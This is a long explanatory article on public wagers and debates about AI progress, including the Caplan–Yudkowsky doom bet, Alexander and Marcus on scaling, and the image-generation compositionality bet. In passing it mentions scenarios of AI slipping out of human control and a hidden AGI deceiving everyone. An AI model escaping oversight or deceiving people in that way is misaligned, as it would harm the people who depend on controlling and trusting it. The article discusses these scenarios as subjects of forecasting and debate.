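# Public bets and exchanges between AI skeptics and writers on AI risk

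## The two sides and how a public bet works

Public bets on artificial intelligence are wagers between writers who disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and with what effects. The parties publish their terms in advance, usually in a newsletter or on a blog, so that readers can hold both to the outcome. The practice is older than ChatGPT but grew quickly from 2022 on. The same people also argued in long written exchanges and occasionally on stage.

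Most of the bettors belong to one of two loose camps. AI skeptics think that current AI is overrated or that its effects will come slowly. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author who has criticised neural networks for decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. Freddie deBoer, an essayist, thinks talk of an AI revolution is mostly hype. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues from the record of past inventions, and estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise.

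AI risk writers think AI may soon become powerful enough to cause catastrophe. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Kokotajlo left the AI company OpenAI in 2024 and then led the writing of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI slips out of human control within a few years. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, co-wrote it. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years and was advising it on its readiness for advanced AI when he left in October 2024.

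The labels conflate how fast AI will advance with how dangerous it is. Marcus doubts that current methods lead to human-level AI, yet he campaigns for regulation. Brundage expects very rapid progress and wants "brakes" on it. Both views appear in a note to *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the text of a bet the two men made in December 2024, and a reader who saw only that note would have trouble telling which of them was the skeptic. Caplan worries about neither the speed nor the danger. The distinction matters for interpreting the results because nearly all the bets are about speed. If Marcus wins one, AI has advanced more slowly than his opponent expected, but the case for regulating it may be no weaker.

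### The parts of a bet

A disagreement about the future of AI usually starts out too vague to bet on. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls such a dispute "vague poetry". Turning it into a test whose result both sides will accept is called operationalization, and it takes most of the effort in arranging a bet.

In an invented example, Ruth claims that AI will soon translate fiction as well as people do, and Tom doubts it. To test the claim, they agree that five working translators will read one chapter of a new novel in two unlabelled versions, one by a machine and one by a professional. Ruth wins if at least three prefer the machine's version. The deadline is the end of 2030. An editor they both trust will act as judge, choosing the novel and the translators and settling any dispute over the rules. Ruth is more confident than Tom, so she offers three-to-one odds,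 staking $300 against his $100.

Whether the bet is a good one for Ruth depends on how likely she thinks she is to win. Call that chance p, her own stake s and Tom's stake t. On average she gains

p × t − (1 − p) × s

which comes to zero when

p = s / (s + t).

A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For Ruth, who stakes $300 against Tom's $100, it is 300/400, or 75%. For Tom it is 100/400, or 25%. If Ruth thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, her expected gain is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300 = $60. If Tom puts Ruth's chance at 60%, and so his own at 40%, his expected gain is 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100, which is also $60. They can agree to the bet because each expects to gain from it.

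An onlooker can infer from Ruth's acceptance that she puts her chance of winning above 75%, but not whether she puts it at 76% or 99%. Even that inference holds only if she is betting for the money. Many public bettors instead want attention for an argument, or like the terms because the other side was generous. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from their odds.

Headlines also tend to overstate how much evidence a single bet provides. If Ruth wins, an event has happened that she gave a 90% chance and Tom gave 60%, so the result favours her view over his by a factor of only 1.5. If she loses, the result favours Tom's view by a factor of four, because he gave that outcome a 40% chance and she gave it 10%. The more confident party therefore risks more damage to their reputation, as well as more money.

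### A bet on the end of the world

The oldest bet in this literature that people still cite is between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that an AI outside human control could kill everyone. The bet is unusual because one of its two outcomes would leave nobody to settle it.

Yudkowsky and Caplan had first argued in writing. Yudkowsky asked which steps of his case Caplan denied. One was the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal, so an intelligent AI won't necessarily be kind. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with no ill will toward people might still destroy them because it has other uses for the matter they are made of. Caplan (2016) granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

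The bet followed in January 2017. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had drafted. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if "nonaligned" AI has not ended the world before 00:00 GMT on January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" at that time, even if a disaster has killed nine people in ten.

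Most of the remaining clauses deal with strange cases:

- If someone deliberately ends the world with an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do about everything a capable human mind can do) that obeys orders, Caplan wins. If someone builds an AGI and simply turns it loose, he does not.
- If everything looks normal on the day, the world counts as intact, even if someone argues that humanity lives in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is deceiving everyone.
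- If the case is still unclear, a third party acceptable to both decides, and the main consideration is who or what controls the resources of space that humanity might one day have used.
- If Caplan dies, his heirs may collect. Yudkowsky's main heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

The bet is unusual in its order of payment. In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event. A pessimist who bet on extinction on those terms could only lose, because he would pay if the world survived and could neither collect nor use his winnings if it ended. Caplan (2026) describes the solution in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Yudkowsky can use Caplan's $100 for as long as the world lasts, and Caplan gets his money back with a profit if it lasts long enough.

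That makes the bet look much like a loan. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a yearly return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%, and this is a real return because the repayment rises with inflation. Caplan calculated the same figure and called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". In an essay on what interest rates imply about advanced AI, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%, and that the rate on 30-year US debt was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

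The terms of the bet don't show that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 more likely than not. He is $100 up if the world ends and $100 down, in 2017 money, if it does not, so the break-even formula gives 50%. But that formula is for stakes that change hands at the same moment, and these payments are thirteen years apart. The economist Scott Sumner, the first to comment under Caplan's post, noticed this problem. He asked whether he would still owe the bank for his house after the end of the world, and thought that the wager, apart from its publicity, was "really just a loan".

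Taking Sumner's question further shows that the choice on both sides should depend on interest rates and trust, not on the probability of doom. Someone who can borrow from a bank at 2% above inflation should prefer the bank to Caplan, however sure they are of doom, because the bank won't be collecting after the end of the world either, while someone who can borrow only at 15% should prefer Caplan even if they think doom is impossible. As the lender, Caplan needs to compare returns only in a world that survives, since government bonds also pay nothing if the world ends, and 5.5% from the bet beats 1.6% from bonds. One commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

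Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on the post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016. In one he bet against Donald Trump's election, and in the other he underestimated AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky's idea, at least half a joke, was to use that winning streak to help humanity survive. But he added that a world that lasted until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

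Nobody else took Caplan's terms until 2026, when Greg Colbourn accepted $250 and promised to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, this amounts to borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Anyone with ordinary credit could borrow at a lower rate, so Colbourn presumably made the bet to go on record. Sumner thought in 2017 that such a bet was fine as a public declaration.

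Caplan drew a harsher conclusion. He wrote that he had never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that people who took the view seriously obviously would. He has a point, since borrowing is the one financial move that pays off if humanity goes extinct, but this proves less than he thinks. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, collects the reasons why a sincere pessimist might live normally. Someone who borrows expecting collapse in 2029 is financially ruined before it arrives in 2032. A person trying to persuade officials can lose influence by looking eccentric. And people who learn that they have a fatal illness change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs, though nobody takes this as a sign that they disbelieve the diagnosis. A reader of the essay added what may be the best reply, which is that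 even if there is a 95% chance that everything vanishes, one should still plan for the other 5%, because savings matter only in that case.

The essay recommends betting on intermediate events instead. Both parties will be alive to see the result of such a bet, and a forecaster who is right about what AI can do in two years gains some credibility on what it may do in ten.

### A debate in place of a bet

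A staged debate reaches more people than a bet does and lets them hear reasons, but it may not be a good measure of who is right. The largest debate on AI risk took place in Toronto on June 22, 2023, as part of the Munk Debates, a series that polls its audience before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, argued against it.

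LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion but agreed on little else. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, LeCun compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe. He considered it a hard engineering problem that engineers would solve as they built the technology, and he said they would not build it if they couldn't solve the problem. He assumed that machines with superhuman intelligence would come. Mitchell did not, at least for the foreseeable future. According to Karl von Wendt's summary of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), she called the danger ungrounded speculation and expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. On how fast AI would advance, LeCun's view was closer to Bengio and Tegmark's than to Mitchell's.

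Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said that they might change their minds. Then the voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first reported a result of 61% to 39% and later corrected it to 64% to 36%. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains ground. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) therefore lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two thirds of the voters still sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

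A three-point shift is weak evidence for a verdict. Nobody has published how many people answered the email. Even with 500 responses from a random sample of the audience, chance alone could easily move the figure by two points either way, and people who choose to answer an email are not a random sample. Von Wendt, who openly favoured the losing side, offered another explanation that he called highly speculative. He suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage, and that undecided listeners moved to the middle. If he was right, the vote reflected how the organisers had picked the teams.

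The bigger problem is that the motion gave no date or probability. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun likened it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A listener who thought it was 2% could reasonably have voted either way. Nothing that happens later can show that the audience voted wrongly, and no speaker stood to lose anything if the vote was wrong.

LeCun came closer to a bet in his interview with The Hub than anyone did on stage. "My bet is that within five years," he said, language models of the current type would disappear, replaced by more controllable systems that can reason and plan. The claim has a deadline, June 2028, but LeCun named no judge, opponent or stake. He also left unclear whether a model that still writes one word after another, but reasons at length before it answers, would count for or against him.

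## Alexander and Marcus on whether larger models stop making mistakes, June 2022

In June 2022 Alexander and Marcus wrote two posts each about why large language models (LLMs) make silly mistakes. Alexander expected most of them to disappear as the models grew, while Marcus thought they came from a design flaw that growth would not fix. LLMs are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, in 2020.

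The exchange began with a bet. Alexander had asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for stained-glass windows and got muddled pictures. He predicted that a slightly better model would solve most of the problems, and a reader called Vitor offered to bet against him. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) explained why he accepted. He had noticed a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic ("usually Gary Marcus") lists trivial tasks that it fails, and a bigger model then does those tasks while the critic looks for harder ones.

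As an illustration, Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly when Marcus tried them in January 2020. In one, two trophies were on a table, another was added, and the model had to fill in the total. GPT-2 had answered five, and the new model answered three. In another, the speaker grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos, and the model had to fill in the language they spoke fluently. GPT-2 had answered Creole, and the new model answered Greek. But the new model still got some wrong. When the speaker left some keys in a pub and went home, it said the keys were in a purse. Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine answers as right, depending on how strictly they were judged.

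Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the wording of the prompts. Both models described a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, as fluent in Spanish, which Marcus had counted as a failure. Alexander pointed out that Americans don't tell each other they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess at how the sentence continues. When he changed the prompt to be about a Trenton native's first language, the model gave English.

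He then tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in August 2020, when Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote about it in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The old GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." In the new version's continuation, the person takes a sip to find out whether the grape juice has spoiled the taste. Alexander scored the new version 4.5 out of 6 on these prompts. He concluded that Marcus's examples didn't identify what the models lacked, since each new model corrected most of them, but he stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence.

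### What a rerun can show

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied for himself and Davis. Davis had spotted a bias in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have detected any that the old model got right and the new one got wrong.

Retesting only the prompts that a model failed can exaggerate its improvement. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right half the time, at random. It fails about 50 of them. If a tester reruns those 50, the model will get about 25 right, so its score on them will rise from zero to about 50% even though the model hasn't changed. It would also fail about 25 of the 50 prompts it passed the first time, but a tester who reruns only the failures will miss this. Davis repeated the full set of questions from the Technology Review article and found a more modest gain than Alexander had,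 with fewer outlandish answers and some new successes, but also some new failures.

The objection weakens the second score more than the first. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but he was unsure whether the newest model, which he identified as InstructGPT, was better than the original GPT-3. InstructGPT was GPT-3 after further training on human instructions and ratings, and its largest version had no more parameters than GPT-3. So even if 4.5 out of 6 reflected a real improvement, size did not produce it, and Alexander's title, "AI Size Solves Flubs", claimed too much.

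Marcus also raised the possibility of data contamination, meaning that test questions had appeared in the model's training data, but he could not check because OpenAI kept that data secret. Alexander had partly guarded against this by trying a similar question alongside each of the originals, and he found no sign that OpenAI had patched in answers by hand. Marcus's own evidence was also limited. OpenAI had promised him access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never followed up, so he and Davis borrowed a stranger's access and tried about 150 prompts. He admitted that this gave them no more than "a pretty good hunch".

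Marcus cared less about individual prompts than about the kinds of reasoning they required, such as reasoning about bodies, objects, people and practical plans. He saw "zero qualitative change" in these. In his view, the models still lacked a world-model, an internal representation of things and causes that would let them work out what happens in an unfamiliar situation. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. The model's answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born.

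Marcus then offered to bet, "terms to be negotiated", that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it had the same basic design as GPT-3 with more data, they would find lots of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, and Marcus soon called his own offer a "sucker bet". Alexander was right to decline, since two people searching for errors in a system that answers any question will find some whether it fails one time in three or one time in a thousand. A bet on the failure rate over a fixed set of new questions would have tested their disagreement.

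### Pattern-matching and world-models

In his second post, Alexander discussed the theory behind the examples. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. For the human brain he used 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible because nobody knows how to make the comparison. By these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He did not see how anyone could conclude from this that such networks would never reach human level. His argument is a version of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that neural networks keep gaining abilities as their size, data and computing power grow.

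Two points on a curve can't show where it will level off. If GPT-2 scored 20% on some ideal test of reasoning and GPT-3 scored 40%, a later model might reach 100% or get stuck at 60%. Alexander granted this and described himself as close to 50-50, but he objected to Marcus's apparent certainty. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had only claimed to have evidence, not proof. He argued that researchers had tested scaling with a larger budget than almost any project in history, and that the remaining failures were a reason to fund other approaches. He cited BIG-bench, a large new collection of tests with 442 authors, on which many abilities improved with model size and some did not.

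Alexander also questioned whether people have world-models in the sense Marcus meant. He suspected that the brain starts by predicting patterns and then predicts patterns among those patterns, until the deepest layers behave roughly like logic. On this view, a large enough pattern-matcher develops a world-model without anyone building one in. As evidence, he pointed out that people accept absurd events in dreams and also fail simple reasoning questions. In the 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. One replied that a large city should have them. Scott Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

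Those percentages match 11 and 9.5 correct answers out of 15, so the gap between child and machine was about one and a half questions. The comparison was also unfair to both. Marcus and Davis had picked the prompts because earlier GPT models failed them, which handicapped GPT-3. The child can hardly have known much about Mykonos or hydrochloric acid, while GPT-3 had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A child who has never heard of Mykonos lacks a fact, which is a different problem from losing count of three trophies. Still, if five-year-olds have world-models, the experiment shows that failing some of these questions can't by itself prove that a mind lacks one.

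Marcus answered in a footnote that human weakness is a poor standard for a machine. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody would announce AGI because a computer made arithmetic errors. That is a fair point about what engineers should aim for, but Alexander had asked whether errors reveal a missing mechanism. Marcus came closer to an answer when he added that particular kinds of error can show whether a system works the way a human mind does. A tired adult might lose track of the keys in a story, but would not expect a dead cow to revive in nine months. To support this, he would have had to compare the errors people and models make on the same questions, which neither man did systematically.

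### Five forecasts, two of them accepted

Alexander ended his second post with five forecasts. Two of them concern a paradigm shift, meaning a change in the basic method of AI. Marcus wanted a shift to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs.

| Alexander's forecast | Alexander | Marcus's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
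| 1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
| 2. Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | No figure: "deep learning based" could include hybrids |
| 3. The first system that most people agree is AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | No figure: both sides could claim a hybrid as a descendant |
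| 4. As 3, and without a paradigm shift centred on deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Accepted as a bet; 80% that AGI will need symbol manipulation |
| 5. As 4, and without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum for handling more than short texts | 40% | Accepted as a bet; 90% that AGI will need a shift |

Marcus noted that his 80% was more than double Alexander's 34% (100% minus 66%). The gap was probably wider, because Alexander's 34% includes a 10% chance that AGI will not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, which puts his probability of a neurosymbolic shift between 24% and 34%. They were also estimating slightly different things, since Marcus's figures are for what AGI will need and Alexander's are for what the first AGI will contain, which might include parts it doesn't need.

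Alexander and Marcus disagreed more than enough to bet. On forecast 5, Alexander could have staked $25 against Marcus's $75, and each would have expected to gain $15. If the forecast came true, the result would favour Alexander's view over Marcus's by a factor of four. If it failed, the result would favour Marcus's view by a factor of 1.5.

"So Scott, challenge accepted," Marcus wrote of forecasts 4 and 5, but the two men seem never to have published a stake, a judge or a deadline. Without a deadline, neither forecast can be settled until most people agree that AGI exists, and there may never be a clear moment when they do. Marcus suggested that it should count as a shift if developers stopped simply scaling up and made the language model one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic statements that it could read and write. Alexander used a different standard in forecast 5,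 requiring only that the AGI differ from the AI of 2022 by not much more than the AI of 2022 differed from that of 2015.

### Pinker and Aaronson

The argument spread by email to a wider group, and two of its members published their own exchange later that month. Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist with whom Marcus had done his doctoral research, argued against scaling. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI, replied on his blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) was struck that Marcus and Alexander differed much less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

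Pinker separated two questions that were mixed together in the four posts. The first is the scientific question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3. He thought it clearly doesn't, since GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks well after three years. The second is the engineering question of whether bigger models of this kind will lead to humanlike AI. A machine can match a natural ability by other means, as an aeroplane does, so the answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Much of Marcus's case in June 2022 was stronger as an answer to the scientific question, whereas Alexander's forecasts were about engineering.

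Pinker doubted that more scale would end the blunders, but his main complaint was that "general intelligence" means nothing. He argued that a mechanism can be good at some goal in some environment, but there is no all-purpose power that it could have more of. Aaronson asked him to imagine a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original. Surely anyone would call that superintelligent, Aaronson argued, so the idea makes sense whether or not engineers can build it. Pinker replied that speed gives little help in searching an exponentially large space of theories, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. The first point fails because, as Aaronson noted in the comments, the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space. The second is more serious, at least for sciences that depend on experiments.

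Pinker remarked in passing that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, which was no longer true within a year. Aaronson expected much more clarity by the end of the decade, including on whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Forecast 1 has come true, as Marcus had expected. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus used that phrase to describe Claude Code, a programming agent that the AI company Anthropic built around its language model.

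Forecast 2 has three years to run, and results so far seem to favor Alexander on the type of question that started the argument. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of the exchange gave it the 15 prompts from Alexander's first post, and it answered all 15 correctly. This test again reran old failures, so Davis's bias still applied, and by then the prompts had been online long enough to be in the training data. Another reader reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers. Others soon found new kinds of error, such as naming the wrong word as the third in a sentence. Marcus might well have won the bet on GPT-4, as both men had expected.

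"Few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter test than 15 prompts, and there is no judge to apply it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) wrote that current AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many applications. But the forecast only requires practical reasoning at about the level of a ten-year-old, and a model could meet that standard without being trustworthy enough for work such as running a payroll.

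The other three forecasts can't be judged until most people agree that AGI has arrived. Marcus denied that AGI had arrived even after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguing that a gifted mathematician had to guide Claude for months. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) believed that the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, had "already started", and complained of people who propose a new test whenever AI passes the old one. For now, Forecast 3 looks strong because today's leading systems have a descendant of GPT-3 at their core.

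### What counts as neurosymbolic

Whether forecasts 4 and 5 were right now depends on how one classifies three things that developers have added since 2022: reasoning training, tools and proof checkers. In reasoning training, developers reward a model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and the model learns to write out long chains of steps before answering. Tools let a model write a short program, run it and use the result. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules.

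Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that the first two, reasoning and tools, supported his side. He said reasoning models borrow the classic symbolic techniques of searching through several solutions and combining the results. He also argued that a language model that runs code is a hybrid, because programming languages are symbolic by definition, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that this is obvious. At the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, a chart of scores on a difficult exam showed diminishing gains from computing power and a large jump when the model could use tools. When Apple researchers had models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code, the models broke down at eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting the models write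 code.

In June 2022 Marcus had already praised a neurosymbolic system from the company AI21 that joined a language model to outside tools, so he did not make up the label after the event. Marcus (2023) gave a good example of why tools help in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*. A model still multiplied unreliably after training on 50 million arithmetic records, whereas a calculator follows a rule that works for new numbers. Alexander had used multiplication as an example of an ability that emerges gradually from pattern-matching, but Marcus had the stronger argument on exact arithmetic.

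But a definition this wide makes it hard to identify a shift. Chollet counts even AlphaGo, from 2016, as neurosymbolic. If he is right, neurosymbolic AI was already famous when Alexander forecast that AGI would need no further shift towards it. GPT-4 is also a difficult case for Marcus. It got all 15 prompts right, though the only symbolic parts he suspected it of having were guardrail filters, which block harmful text and can't do tasks such as counting trophies.

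The argument from Claude Code has a similar weakness. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, built largely from if-then rules with 486 branch points, and concluded that "the paradigm has changed". The file shows that Anthropic's engineers wanted predictable behaviour around the model, but not that the rules do the reasoning. Testing that would require running a weak model inside the same rules and a strong model inside much simpler ones, and Marcus offered no such comparison.

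The division of labour is clearer with proof checkers. Marcus stressed that the Riemann proof depended on Lean, a symbolic proof-checking system, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians then confirmed the proof with several checkers. Lean can reject bad steps, but Claude and its human partner had to propose the good ones. Both camps can find support in this, because the symbolic system was essential to the result but was not the source of the ideas.

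Some people who doubt that scaling is enough also object to adding symbolic methods. Yann LeCun, who agreed with Marcus in 2022 that AI needed new discoveries, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. The same article quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, who thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". He cites what he calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

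Direct experiments remain small. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network and tried it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar rules. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, and they concluded that the two kinds of AI work better together than alone. That may be true, but two different neural networks often do better together too. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rivals, but conceded that its makers had built it for one purpose.

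The result of forecast 5 depends on whose yardstick is used. By Marcus's 2022 rule, developers left the old paradigm once they stopped relying on scale and made the language model part of a larger system, and they have done both. Alexander allowed for about as much change as AI went through between 2015 and 2022, which included the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, and the practice of training one model on a large share of the internet. Reasoning training and tools are arguably smaller changes. If people agreed that a larger Claude with a code interpreter was AGI, each man could claim the bet under his own reading of the terms.

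## The bet on image generation, 2022 to 2025

The bet that set off the June 2022 exchange was about compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts and their relations. DALL-E 2 could draw a woman, a raven, a key and a library separately. But when Alexander wanted all four in one stained-glass design, with the bird perched on the woman's shoulder and the key in its beak, he got libraries with stained-glass windows and one half-human, half-raven creature. He expected a better language model to fix most of this "with a few months of future research".

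Vitor, the reader who bet against him, thought this naive. Vitor argued that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that language models had the same defect, since they did well only on requests that left lots of room for interpretation, such as poetry. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, meaning that only an AI about as capable as a person could solve it.

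### The terms

Alexander drafted the terms, which he reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On June 1, 2025, the two would take the best image generator of the day, which Alexander would choose, and have it draw ten images for each of five prompts:

1. a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
2. a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, as an oil painting
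3. a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, as digital art
4. an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
5. a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, would settle any disagreement about the images. He had argued for the scaling hypothesis since 2020 and so was closer to Alexander's outlook than to Vitor's. Some image generators of 2022 refused to draw people, so the two agreed that they could use robots instead.

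The prompts are hard because they ask for unusual combinations. Lipstick normally appears on people, so a model that defaults to the most common arrangement will put it on the astronaut instead of the fox.

The scoring rule, on the other hand, is generous. Suppose a model draws a given prompt correctly with probability p each time. The chance that at least one of ten images is right is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

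A model that is right one time in ten therefore passes a prompt with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Its chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

which comes to about 77%. So a model that got nine images in ten wrong would probably have won the bet for Alexander, and one that was right about one time in fifteen would have given him an even chance. With equal stakes, Vitor's break-even probability was 50%. On this simple model, Vitor needed the best image generator of 2025 to be wrong more than fourteen times in fifteen, which is a far bolder prediction than that nobody would "truly" solve the problem. A reader of Astral Codex Ten later made much the same point, noting that three good images out of fifty could be enough. A win under this rule would show that a model can produce such pictures, but not that anyone could rely on it to do so.

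### From no correct prompts to five

Alexander scored some of the attempts himself. Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI models, scored others. Its founder, Edwin Chen, got involved when readers disputed an early claim of victory.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
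| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | No | No (Alexander: yes) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with red ball | No | No (Alexander: yes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 (Alexander: 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge | Alexander | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Gwern |

Alexander claimed an early win in September 2022, after Google let him run his prompts on two models that were closed to the public. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), he counted three passes for Imagen and two for Parti. Parti also got a third prompt right, but on its eleventh image, one over the limit. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompt for a farmer had to ask for a robot. Alexander accepted the result as a farmer because the robot wore a small hat, and he argued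 that asking for a robot had made the prompt harder.

Surge AI asked ten raters to judge the same pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best picture of the llama, partly because the object at the llama's rear looked more like a globe than a bell. None recognised the robot as a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange to them.

Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail. One person saw a bell around its neck, and another saw one hanging from its snout. This was a better check than asking whether a picture matched its prompt, because people who have read the prompt will look for a bell and may see one in any round object. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

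The raters disagreed about the wording as well as the pictures. In the second prompt, either the cat or the man could be wearing the top hat. Most raters took it to be the cat, but some of those who compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 said their preference depended on the reading. On the fox and farmer prompts they preferred DALL-E 2, which had scored zero.

In January 2024, Chen (2024) reported the next test in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Five raters looked at ten images per prompt from each model. Midjourney got none of its fifty right. DALL-E 3 got nine of the ten cats and two of the ten farmers, but no llama had a bell on its tail and no raven had a key in its mouth. DALL-E 3 came close on the fox. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held it but the lipstick was doubtful. Chen again asked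 people who didn't know the prompt to describe these pictures, and one took the red on the second fox's mouth for a cherry, while another took it for a tongue.

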